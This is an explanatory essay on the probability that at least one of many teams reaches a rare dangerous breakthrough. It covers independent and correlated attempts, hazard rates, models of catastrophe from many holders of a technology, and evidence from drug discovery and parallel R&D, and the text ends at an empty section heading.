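# How the number of independent attempts changes the odds of a rare dangerous breakthrough

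## The question and the basic calculation

When many teams pursue the same goal separately, the chance that at least one of them reaches it can be much higher than the chance of any single team. In a lottery, for example, somebody usually wins even though each ticket is very unlikely to. This becomes a safety problem when the goal is a dangerous breakthrough, meaning a first success that gives someone the means to cause great harm, by accident or on purpose. A laboratory might engineer a virus that spreads too well, or a company might train an AI system that it cannot control. Suppose a thousand teams are working towards such a breakthrough and each has a one in a thousand chance of achieving it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent.

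Anyone who wants to prevent such a breakthrough could watch the leading team, which has the most resources and the highest individual chance of success. If any team succeeds, it will probably be that one, and inspectors can visit one site far more easily than a thousand. Some people in the current debate about AI take this view. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that staff of the leading AI laboratories had issued a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development. They singled out AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control, and the most advanced laboratories are the most likely to build those first.

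The rival answer is to watch the number of attempts. The smaller teams may each have a lower chance of a breakthrough than the leader but a higher chance together, and a rule that binds only the leader would not stop them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, had warned of a similar risk, that a slowdown without a coordinated global mechanism could let the "least cautious" players catch up. The hypothesis that the spread of attempts matters more than the leader holds under some conditions and fails under others, and a short probability calculation shows which quantities determine whether it holds.

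Here, an attempt is one effort by one team over a stated period that could produce the breakthrough. The chance that one attempt succeeds is p, and the number of attempts is n. Attempts are independent if learning that one failed does not change the chance that the others succeed. They are correlated if they share a cause that makes them tend to succeed or fail together.

### The urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial inventions) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys, invariably or by default, the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to wise policy, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation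 of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world first acquires much stronger policing and global governance than it has now. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

In the simplest version of the image, a single hand draws one ball at a time, so the risk depends on how many draws humanity makes over its history. Bostrom then offers a more realistic picture, "a throng of scuffling prospectors" who all reach into the urn at once, so the risk also depends on the number of teams.

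The estimated chance of drawing a black ball from the urn depends heavily on what counts as a draw. Harling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, used Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. After a long run of harmless draws, the chance of at least one black ball in the next batch is roughly the number of coming draws divided by the total of past and coming draws. Counting one draw per year since the beginning of agriculture, Harling got a 1 percent chance of extinction in the next century. Counting only the last 250 years gave 28 percent, counting years of human life lived gave 62 percent, and counting economic output gave 90 percent. The size of the unit hardly matters because it cancels out, so the spread comes from different assumptions about how much inventing humanity has already done compared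 with how much it will do in the next century.

Harling warns against taking the model literally, and Nuño Sempere gave further reasons for caution in a reply to the post. Humans can only observe a history in which they survived, so a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Laplace's law also rules out an urn without black balls, because it makes any event certain given enough time.

### Three ways in which numbers matter

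People who say that "more actors means more risk" may have any of three mechanisms in mind, and the mechanisms call for different remedies.

The simplest mechanism is discovery, since more teams give more chances that somebody makes the breakthrough at all. Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary history in which Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that a nuclear bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could keep quiet and persuade his friends to do the same, but this would not help for long, because scientists elsewhere would find the same thing independently. Only the first success counts for this mechanism, because a second discovery doesn't change whether the breakthrough has occurred.

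The holders are the people who have the means after the discovery and may misuse or mishandle it. There can be many of them even if only one team made the discovery, for instance because that team published its method. Bostrom argues that in any large population some small fraction would use a destructive technology even at great cost to themselves, so if enough people hold it, at least one of them will use it. Secrecy and control of materials can help here in a way they cannot when dozens of teams are each close to making the discovery independently.

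Rivalry also changes how each team behaves. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* presents a counterfactual in which the physicists of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had known that ten more years of study would settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. In present-day AI, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists racing and proliferation as separate factors that worsen the risk from AI. In its account, proliferation puts misuse within reach of more people, and it also makes a coordinated pause harder by increasing the number of actors able to do frontier development.

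In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models how much rivalry alone might raise the risk of catastrophe. Competing laboratories choose how much of their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to devote to making models more capable, and a laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of a commercial prize. In the calibrated scenario, two laboratories devote 11 percent each, three devote 50 percent, and four devote 95 percent, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two laboratories to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. This increase comes entirely from changed behaviour, because in this version the industry's total danger at any given common speed does not depend on the number of laboratories. When Gan instead gives every laboratory a fixed hazard of its own, each may slow down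 as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases computed, from one laboratory to five. The inputs are illustrative judgments, so the percentages are not reliable estimates, but the model is useful for separating the effect of changed behaviour from the added hazard of more laboratories.

Discovery and holders fit the same simple calculation. Rivalry does not, because it alters p while n changes.

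### The chance of at least one success

Take n independent attempts, each with chance p of success. One attempt fails with chance 1 − p. Because the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is the product of the separate chances, (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one succeeds, so:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, there is a simpler approximation. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is then very nearly −p, so (1 − p)^n is very nearly e^(−np), and the chance of at least one success is about 1 − e^(−np). The product np is the expected number of successes. A thousand attempts with a one-in-a-thousand chance each produce one success on average. Ten thousand attempts at one in ten thousand do too, and they carry almost exactly the same risk. The approximation is inaccurate when single attempts are likely to succeed. For two attempts at 50 percent each,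 it gives 63 percent, but the true figure is 75 percent.

With p fixed at 0.1 percent, the numbers run as follows.

| Attempts (n) | Expected successes (np) | Chance of at least one success | What one more attempt adds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.090 |
| 693 | 0.693 | 50% | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.037 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95% | 0.005 |

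The chance of at least one success at first grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, then levels off because it cannot exceed 100 percent. With ten teams, two successes in the same period almost never happen, so the separate chances add up to 1 percent. With a hundred teams they add up to 10 percent, but the true figure is 9.5 percent because adding them double-counts the cases in which more than one team succeeds. With a thousand teams, such cases are common. The average is one success, but there is about a 37 percent chance of none and about a 26 percent chance of two or more.

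An additional team changes the outcome only if it succeeds and every other team fails, so it raises the chance of a breakthrough by p × (1 − p)^n, shown in the last column. In a field of ten, a newcomer adds nearly its full 0.1 percentage points. In a field of three thousand, it adds a twentieth of that. Any one team in a crowded field therefore has a sound excuse for continuing, since another team would very probably succeed if it stopped. The excuse doesn't hold for the field as a whole, because the chance would fall to zero if all the teams stopped.

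For the same reason, cutting the number of teams reduces the risk by a larger proportion when there are few teams. Going from 100 teams to 50 nearly halves the chance, from 9.5 percent to 4.9 percent, while going from 3,000 to 1,500 lowers it only from 95 percent to 78 percent.

Such cuts help even less when the numbers are uncertain. Bostrom considers an intervention that halves the number of people willing to destroy civilisation, and guesses that it would lower the risk from easy means of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent, because the number of such people needed for a catastrophe is uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving a number moves it by 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, that is 5 to 10 percent of the range, which agrees with his guess.

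Teams in real fields seldom have the same chance of success. The exact chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 minus the product of all the teams' chances of failure. When every team's chance of success is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−s), where s is the sum of those chances. A leader with a 5 percent chance adds as much to s as fifty teams with 0.1 percent each.

The attempts are not fully independent either. The formula can account for this by using the effective number of attempts, which is the number of independent attempts that would give the same chance of at least one success. Suppose a thousand teams each have a 0.1 percent chance of success, but share so many methods that the chance of at least one success is 9.5 percent instead of 63 percent. Their effective number is then 100. Bostrom uses a similar phrase, the "effective number of independent actors", for the quantity that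 better coordination would reduce.

### Hazard rates and the chance of being first

So far, an attempt has meant a single try over a fixed period. But teams keep trying month after month, and a hazard rate is a more convenient way to describe this. A team's hazard rate is its chance of success per unit of time, given that it has not yet succeeded. Economists use the same idea for disasters. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a 1 percent monthly hazard of losing control over AI. Over a year, this hazard adds up to 0.12, so the probability of losing control within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

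Hazard rates add across teams as well as across months. In a very short interval dt, a team with rate λ₁ has a 1 − λ₁dt chance of not succeeding, and a second, independent team with rate λ₂ has a 1 − λ₂dt chance. Multiplying the two gives 1 − (λ₁ + λ₂)dt, plus a term in dt² that becomes negligible as the interval shrinks. The pair therefore behaves like a single team with rate λ₁ + λ₂. The same is true for any number of independent teams, so if their rates sum to Λ, the chance of at least one success by time t is 1 − e^(−Λt).

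This matters for rules that set a limit per team, because the total risk still depends on how many teams there are. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the example of a regulation requiring companies to incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. One company at that limit carries a yearly risk of 11 percent. If the companies' risks are independent, three companies at the limit have a combined hazard of 0.36 over the year, which gives a risk of 30 percent, and ten companies have a risk of 70 percent.

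The sum of the rates, Λ, also determines the average time to the first success, which is 1/Λ when the rates are constant. Removing half of a set of equal teams therefore doubles the average wait, even where it hardly changes whether the breakthrough eventually happens. For example, 3,000 teams with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year each have a combined rate of three per year and produce the breakthrough after four months on average, while 1,500 teams take eight months.

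A team's chance of being first is its share of the total rate. In a short interval dt, team i has a chance λᵢdt of succeeding, and all the teams together have a chance Λdt. If the first success occurs in that interval, the chance that it was team i's is therefore λᵢ/Λ. With constant rates, this ratio is the same in every interval, so it holds for the whole race.

If a leading team has a hazard of 1 percent a month and twenty smaller teams have 0.1 percent each, the leader is ten times as likely to be first as any other team. But the combined hazard is 3 percent a month, so the leader has only a one-third chance of being first, and the chance that one of the smaller teams gets there first is two thirds. The team most likely to be first can therefore have less than an even chance of being first.

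*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same kind of addition to two national AI programmes, a leader and a follower that keeps racing. In its scenario, the leader pauses for twelve months to do safety work. Counting the risk only until the first programme completes its development gives a 29 percent global probability of catastrophe, with 19 points from the leader and 10 from the follower. Counting until the follower also finishes gives 94 percent. Most of the difference comes from the extra time over which the follower's risk accumulates, which an analysis of the leader alone would miss.

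A constant hazard rate assumes that a team that has failed for ten years is as likely to succeed next month as it was in its first month. This assumption fits accidents better than research, where teams learn from their failures and sometimes give up. If the rates change, the teams' rates at any moment still add up to the total rate, but each team's share of that total changes over time.

### Many holders: the models of Sotos and Cooper

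In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2019) applies the calculation to the second mechanism above, the number of holders. Few people have so far been able to end technical civilisation, but Sotos argues that biotechnology may give that power to thousands or millions, and asks how long a civilisation would last under those conditions.

The model has two parameters. E is the number of people who hold a means of ending civilisation, and P is each person's chance per year of triggering it. The hazard rates add up to E × P per year, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−EPt). That chance falls to one half when E × P × t equals 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so median survival is about 0.7/(E × P) years. Mean survival is 1/(E × P) years.

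For E, Sotos counted 179,765 authors with five or more papers on genetic techniques in PubMed, the database of biomedical literature. If each has a one in ten million chance per year of triggering the catastrophe (P = 10⁻⁷), the combined hazard is about 1.8 percent a year and median survival is about 39 years. If the chance is one in a hundred million (P = 10⁻⁸), median survival is about 390 years. Sotos summarises the predicted survival as decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about how people behave.

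The result is striking for such small values of P. If P is one in ten million a year, a town of 100,000 such people would go a century, on average, before one of them ended civilisation. But because E and P enter only as a product, any error in P carries over fully to the answer. Nobody has measured P, since civilisation has not ended and there are no cases to count. Laboratory accidents happen often enough to count, so related estimates based on them are more reliable.

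The model belongs to the debate over the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the assumption that Earth is nothing special and the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, proposed that every community of organisms that reaches its space-faring age will almost at once use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Sotos generalises Cooper's model by letting the number of holders and the yearly chance take any value, and by allowing means other than a pathogen. The fraction of civilisations surviving halves with every median lifetime, so after eighty median lifetimes about one in 10²⁴ remains. Sotos offers this as a reason why we see no sign of alien civilisations.

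As a forecast for Earth, the model depends on three assumptions. One is that every holder already has the full means to end civilisation. A biologist with five papers on genetic techniques cannot do that today, so the 179,765 authors stand in for people who might be able to if the techniques became powerful and easy enough. If only one author in a hundred ever reached that position, the 39 years would become 3,900.

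The basic calculation also assumes that E and P stay constant. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in the draft paper *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, call that assumption unfounded for a civilisation whose technology keeps getting cheaper. They start from the same formula, written as 1 − (1 − p)^(nT) for n groups over T years, where p is each group's yearly chance. With 100 groups and a yearly chance of one in 100,000 each, the risk would take about a century to reach 10 percent and about 3,000 years to reach 95 percent. When they let the number of groups grow exponentially, the risk in their example rises from 1.4 percent to 99 percent within ten years.

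The example's arithmetic overstates how fast the risk grows. Its formula multiplies the current number of groups by all the years that have passed, as if every group had been there from the start. Adding up the hazard year by year gives a risk of 36 percent at the end of that decade instead of 99, and the risk reaches 99 percent between four and five years later. The main point still holds. If the number of groups grows exponentially, the risk goes from slight to near-certain in something like a decade, and a tenfold error in p moves the date by only about five years. If the number of groups stayed constant, the same error would change the waiting time by a factor of ten.

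The remaining assumption, that all the holders act independently, is the hardest to defend. Authors of genetics papers share laboratories, suppliers and safety rules, and several of them often sign the same paper. A good defence against engineered pathogens would stop many attempts at once, and a war might provoke many at once. In an extreme case, the authors might come in groups of a hundred whose members all acted together or not at all, with each group having the same yearly chance that Sotos assigns to a person. Each author would be as dangerous as before, but median survival at P = 10⁻⁷ would again be about 3,900 years, because shared causes concentrate the successes in fewer years.

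## Attempts that fail for the same reason: what drug discovery shows

Shared causes matter for discovery as much as for misuse. If a hundred teams try to build the same device and it is physically impossible, all hundred will fail, and so will the next hundred. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n doesn't account for this because it treats each failure as independent of the others. Drug discovery is a good field for studying the problem because companies have recorded what happened to thousands of candidate drugs, many of which rest on the same biological idea.

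### A route that may not work

Suppose that all the teams follow one route to the breakthrough. The route works at all with probability q. If it works, each team succeeds with probability r, independently of the others. If it doesn't, every team fails. A single team's chance is therefore p = qr. For the field as a whole, the route has to work and at least one team has to succeed on it:

P(at least one success) = q[1 − (1 − r)^n]

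The bracket cannot exceed 1, so the total can never exceed q, however many teams join.

If q is 1 percent and r is 10 percent, each team's chance is 0.1 percent, the figure used in the earlier examples. A hundred independent teams would have a 9.5 percent chance of producing the breakthrough, but a hundred teams on the shared route have only a 1 percent chance, and so do a thousand. The effective number of attempts is about 10 for both shared-route groups, because ten independent teams at 0.1 percent each would carry the same risk. When q is small, the effective number never rises much above 1/r.

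The 1 percent reflects uncertainty about whether the route works. If it does, a hundred teams are practically certain to achieve the breakthrough, and if it doesn't, none of them can. Studying the route would therefore improve a risk estimate more than counting the teams. Evidence that raised q from 1 to 20 percent would raise the total probability by the same amount, while going from 100 teams to 1,000 would add almost nothing.

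The effect of a shared obstacle depends on where the difficulty lies. If the route has a 50 percent chance of working, and each team has a 0.2 percent chance of success when it does, each team's overall chance is again 0.1 percent. The chance that at least one team succeeds is then 9.1 percent with a hundred teams, close to the figure for independent attempts, and 43 percent with a thousand. Two fields can therefore have the same number of teams and the same chance per team but very different total risks.

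### When the common chance is uncertain

A route that either works or doesn't is the extreme case. More often, the problem may turn out to be easy, hard or nearly impossible, and nobody knows which. One way to represent this is to let p follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for an unknown probability, with parameters a and b and mean a/(a + b). All the teams share the same p, and once p is fixed they succeed or fail independently.

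The chance that all n teams fail is the product of n probabilities, one for each team. The first team fails with probability b/(a + b). Its failure is slight evidence that the problem is hard, so the second team fails with the slightly higher probability (b + 1)/(a + b + 1), and so on for the remaining teams.

With a = 0.1 and b = 99.9, the mean is again 0.1 percent, but the distribution is very lopsided. There is a better than even chance that p is below one in 100,000, and about a 2 percent chance that it is above 1 percent. The last column of the table gives the results for this case, with effective numbers in brackets.

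| Teams | Independent, 0.1% each | Shared route (q = 1%, r = 10%) | Uncertain common chance (mean 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% (6.5) | 0.95% (9.6) |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% (10) | 6.7% (70) |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% (10) | 21% (240) |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1.0% (10) | 37% (460) |

In the beta case, the chance that at least one team succeeds approaches 100 percent as teams are added, but it rises very slowly. Once the field is large, each tenfold increase in teams cuts the chance that nobody succeeds by only about a fifth.

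The dependence behind these numbers would be hard to notice by watching a few teams. In the beta example, one failure lowers the next team's chance only from 0.1 to 0.099 percent, and the correlation coefficient between any two teams' results is about 1 percent. Yet this slight dependence cuts the chance that at least one of a thousand teams succeeds from 63 to 21 percent. One success would raise every other team's chance much more, from 0.1 to about 1.1 percent, or to 10 percent in the shared-route example.

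### Two kinds of spread

Teams can differ in their chance of success, p, and observers can be unsure how hard the problem is for all of them. Both mean that p may lie above or below its average, but they move the overall chance of at least one success in opposite directions.

Two independent teams with a 5 percent chance each have a 9.75 percent chance of at least one success. If one team has a 10 percent chance and the other has none, the average is the same, but the chance of at least one success rises to 10 percent because the two teams can't both succeed. In general, for a fixed average, the chance that all independent teams fail is highest when their chances are equal. If instead there are even odds that both teams have a 10 percent chance or both have none, the chance of at least one success is half of 19 percent, or 9.5 percent. These differences are tiny with two teams, but with a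 thousand, uncertainty about the common chance makes a large difference, while known differences between teams still make almost none.

| | 2 teams, average 5% | 1,000 teams, average 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All teams equal | 9.75% | 63.23% |
| Half the teams have double the average, half have none | 10% | 63.25% |
| Even odds that all have double or all have none | 9.5% | 43.2% |

Uncertainty about how good each team is has no effect if learning about one team would reveal nothing about the others, because only each team's average chance of success enters the product.

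This distinction corrects a remark in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, where Sotos models how long a civilisation survives when E people each have a yearly chance P of ending it. Sotos says that any distribution of P around a given mean would shorten survival, and that the model's figures are therefore a best case. This is true when P differs between people, but the effect is negligible. With 179,765 people and a mean P of one in ten million, median survival is 38.6 years if everyone has the same P. It falls only to 38.2 years in the most extreme spread, where one person has the entire yearly hazard of 1.8 percent and everybody else has none.

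Sotos gives the example of a person whose P is 1, such as someone who learns the techniques in order to end civilisation. That person would end it within the year, but would also raise the average P among 179,765 people to at least 5.6 in a million, 56 times the assumed mean. The catastrophe in this example comes from the higher mean rather than the spread.

The remark gets the direction of the effect wrong when the uncertainty is about a value of P that all holders share. Suppose everyone's P is equally likely to be 1.9 in ten million or 0.1 in ten million. The mean is still one in ten million, but median survival rises from 39 years to about 65. This is because the probability of surviving y years, (1 − P)^(Ey), curves upwards as a function of P, so its average is higher than its value at the average P. This is limited comfort, since in the worse of the two cases the median is only 20 years.

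### How often drugs succeed

A candidate drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before the company applies for approval. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in larger groups. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses data for 2014 to 2023, puts the chance of approval for a drug entering Phase I at 6.7 percent. About 47 percent of programmes complete Phase I, 28 percent of those complete Phase II, and 55 percent of those complete Phase III. Regulators eventually approve 92 percent of the drugs submitted to them.

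The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, found an average of 14.3 percent across 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, with individual companies ranging from 8 to 23 percent. They counted each active ingredient once and its first approval as a success, so a drug tested against five diseases and approved for one is a success. Pooling the companies' 2,092 ingredients and 274 approvals gives 13.1 percent. Earlier estimates ranged from under 7 to over 25 percent.

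Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, reviewed published figures going back to 1963 and found that the failure rate for drug candidates entering human trials had stayed between 80 and 91 percent. Several of these researchers belong to organisations that oppose animal testing, and they use the result to argue for replacing it, but the range agrees with the industry's own figures.

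None of these rates shows how often candidates fail for the same reason. If twenty candidates each have a 6.7 percent chance of approval and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is 75 percent. But each candidate would also have a 6.7 percent chance if all twenty relied on the same biological target, the target had a 13.4 percent chance of being the right one, and each candidate had an even chance of approval if it was. The chance of at least one approval would then be only about 13 percent.

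Known differences between disease areas matter far less for the overall chance of at least one success. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the longer analysis behind Norstella's article, gives approval rates ranging from 4.5 percent for respiratory diseases to 19.1 percent for blood diseases. With ten independent candidates in each of these two areas, the chance of at least one success would be 92.4 percent. If all twenty had the average of the two rates, it would be 91.9 percent.

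### Failures and successes that come together

A drug can fail because the molecule is bad or because the biological idea behind it is wrong. One molecule's toxicity may be only weak evidence about its rivals, but if blocking a certain protein does not help patients, every drug that only blocks that protein will fail. Filipova and colleagues attribute 77 percent of failures to biological causes such as toxicity, lack of effect or poor absorption. That category includes both kinds of failure, so the 77 percent is not an estimate of how many failures have a shared cause.

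For many years, much of the search for an Alzheimer's treatment relied on the idea that the protein fragment amyloid-beta drives the disease. One approach was to block BACE1, an enzyme the body needs to make amyloid-beta. Between 2017 and 2019, Merck, Janssen, Eli Lilly with AstraZeneca, Novartis with Amgen, and Eisai with Biogen all stopped advanced trials of drugs that did this. Several of the drugs seemed to make patients' thinking slightly worse. The five programmes had large budgets and used different molecules, but they tested nearly the same hypothesis.

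Such a run of failures also lowers the odds for the next attempt. Suppose a target has a 50 percent chance of being right and, if it is, each drug has a 20 percent chance of success. After five failures, the chance that the target is right falls to about 25 percent, and the next drug's chance of success falls from 10 to about 5 percent. Related approaches may still work even after such failures. Antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain also failed repeatedly, but American regulators approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024 after trials in which the drugs modestly slowed decline. These antibodies act on amyloid differently and avoided the obstacle that the BACE1 drugs shared.

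The COVID-19 vaccines show that attempts can also succeed for the same reason. Nearly all the leading candidates trained the immune system on the virus's spike protein, which turned out to be a good target. Pfizer with BioNTech, Moderna, AstraZeneca with Oxford University, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax all produced vaccines that worked. But a good target didn't guarantee success. The German company CureVac also aimed at the spike protein, using the same kind of technology as Pfizer and Moderna, and its first vaccine was only 48 percent effective.

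Vaccine candidates can share causes of failure at several levels, and a portfolio calculation has to include each level. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the target is right, a 50 percent chance that any given technology can deliver it, and a 40 percent chance that a candidate succeeds if both of these hold. A single candidate then has a 16 percent chance of success. Twenty independent candidates with that chance would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. If five candidates use each of four technologies, the chance of at least one success is 73 percent. If all twenty use the same technology, it is 40 percent, which is lower than the 47 percent for just four candidates that each use a different technology.

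Recent results with AI-designed drugs also fit the distinction between the molecule and the idea behind it. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled programmes at small companies succeeded in Phase I, well above comparable programmes without AI. In Phase II, where drugs first have to show that they work, the two groups had similar success rates. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes the same pattern, with success rates of nearly 90 percent in Phase I and about 40 percent in Phase II, which is in line with the historical average.

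In terms of the formula, AI may so far have improved r more than q, by producing better molecules for the same biological ideas. However, the samples are small, and the AI-derived programmes might have done well in Phase I without AI. The cancer review cites Bender and colleagues, who observe that most such programmes address established biology with chemistry that is unlikely to cause safety problems.

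### Better tests or more candidates

Drug discovery became less productive even as researchers became able to make and test far more molecules, which suggests that numbers were not what mattered most. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites figures showing that chemists in the 1980s and 1990s became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per person per year. The cost of testing molecules against proteins fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. Yet the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. This trend, called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), made the research cost of each approved drug nearly a hundred times as high over those sixty years.

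Scannell and Bosley use a model of screening to explain how this could happen. Every candidate has a true value, which is how well it would do in patients, and a score on a laboratory test. Researchers pursue only the candidates with the highest scores. The correlation between score and true value, which the paper calls predictive validity, determines how reliably a high score indicates a high true value. Testing more candidates lets researchers be choosier, but it doesn't make the test more accurate.

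Suppose that 1 percent of candidates would succeed in patients, the correlation is 0.4, and researchers pursue the top one in 10,000. Under the model's assumptions, about 21 percent of the candidates they pursue will succeed. Screening ten times as many and pursuing only the top one in 100,000 raises this to 28 percent. Increasing the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5, with no extra screening, raises it to 35 percent. Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, a gain of 0.1 in the correlation helped more than a tenfold increase in candidates, and at a correlation of zero, screening more candidates does not help.

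Several weaker tests are a poor substitute for one good test if they share the same faults. In one of the paper's examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome finds one good drug for every 14 candidates screened. With three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and with one another, it takes 70 candidates to find one good drug, and more of the candidates that pass are duds.

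To explain the decline, Scannell and Bosley propose that a laboratory model of a disease that predicts human results well soon yields a treatment, and research then moves on to diseases whose models predict badly. The weak point of this hypothesis is that nobody can measure predictive validity precisely, since that would require testing large numbers of unpromising drugs in people. The record since then is mixed. Their paper already noted an upturn in approvals from about 2012, which it attributed to better models of rare diseases and particular cancers. According to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*, American approvals rose from an average of 25 a year in 2000–2010 to about 50 a year in 2018–2024, with 46 in 2025. But Schuhmacher and colleagues cite a research cost of 6.1 billion dollars per new drug, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that recent improvements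 in trial productivity had not lasted.

A test that every laboratory uses links their chances of success. If it is misleading, thousands of laboratories will pursue the wrong candidates, and having so many will add little to the chance of a breakthrough. But publishing a better test raises every laboratory's chance at once. This could increase the total chance more than having ten times as many teams would, yet it wouldn't show up in a count of the teams.

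### When parallel projects pay

The economics of parallel research began with Nelson's (1959) *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, which examined when the US Air Force should pay for several competing designs of the same weapon. Nelson concluded that this made most sense when the technical advance was large, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system.

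His 1961 article gives a worked example, which *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out. A prototype of a new fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of proving to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and continue with a good one if there is one. In the last column, each month of waiting counts as a cost of $1 million.

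| Prototypes | Expected cost (million dollars) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 58 | 148 |
| 2 | 88 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a bad design. When delay is also given a dollar value, building three is best. But the benefit depends on the designs being different. If they all relied on the same untested engine, and that engine determined whether the design was good, each extra prototype would cost 10 million dollars and save no time.

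Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. Building as many as three prototypes in sequence, and stopping at the first good one, costs only 80.4 million dollars on average but takes 65.7 months. Working in parallel therefore costs more but is faster, which is worthwhile when success is valuable and any single approach is unlikely to work. The case for working in sequence is even stronger when one project's results improve the next.

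The atomic bomb project is Scherer's most famous example of the parallel strategy. US authorities at first supported five ways of producing fissile material, each with an expected cost of about 100 million dollars in 1942, and kept four of them going into production. The ranking of the methods by apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so committing early to the favourite could easily have failed.

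A single sponsor who assigns each team a different approach can do even better than independent attempts would. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, note that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, which nobody can identify in advance. If there are ten equally likely approaches and ten teams each take a different one, one team is certain to have the right one. If each team instead chose at random, the chance that at least one had it would be 65 percent. When the teams take different approaches, one team's failure makes the others more likely to succeed, so the effective number of attempts exceeds the actual number.

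### Why competitors choose similar projects

Rival teams have no sponsor to assign them different routes, and Dasgupta and Maskin argue that such teams tend to choose projects that are too similar. In their model, two teams each pick a project from a range. The closer the two projects are, the more their results are correlated, and unusual projects cost more or are less likely to succeed. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, whichever team produced it, but each team cares a great deal about winning because the winner takes the whole reward.

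A small example shows how this leads to imitation. Suppose two teams use the same familiar approach, which has a 40 percent chance of working. They succeed or fail together and split the prize, so each can expect 20 percent of it. An unusual approach has a 20 percent chance of working, independent of whether the familiar one works. A team that switched to it could expect only 16 percent of the prize, so neither team switches. Yet a switch would raise the chance that somebody solves the problem from 40 to 52 percent. The rival would get all of that 12-point gain plus the 4 points lost by the team that switched. Its expected share would rise from 20 to 36 percent because it would more often win alone.

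Dasgupta and Maskin call their conclusion tentative, but apply it to their own profession, in which academics "work on projects which are far too similar". Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found instead that neither society nor competing firms have any preference for correlation in itself. The two findings are compatible. Dasgupta and Maskin agree that if unusual projects were as cheap and promising as familiar ones, rivals would spread out as widely as is best for society. Projects become too similar when unusual ones cost more or are less promising. Competition can also encourage variety. In the later model *The road not taken*, firms are drawn to the cheapest approaches, but those that succeed by the same approach have to share the market, which gives some firms a reason to choose a different one.

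This similarity is wasteful in medicine, but it would partly protect against a dangerous breakthrough because it lowers the chance that anybody succeeds. The protection ends with the first success, because the same similarity then helps others to follow. Dasgupta and Maskin quote a history of the transistor in which Braun and MacDonald estimated that, by the end of 1947, perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made one just from knowing that it was possible. On the shared route described earlier, there is only a 1 percent chance that any of a hundred teams succeeds, but if the route works, we would expect about ten of them to succeed.

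### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

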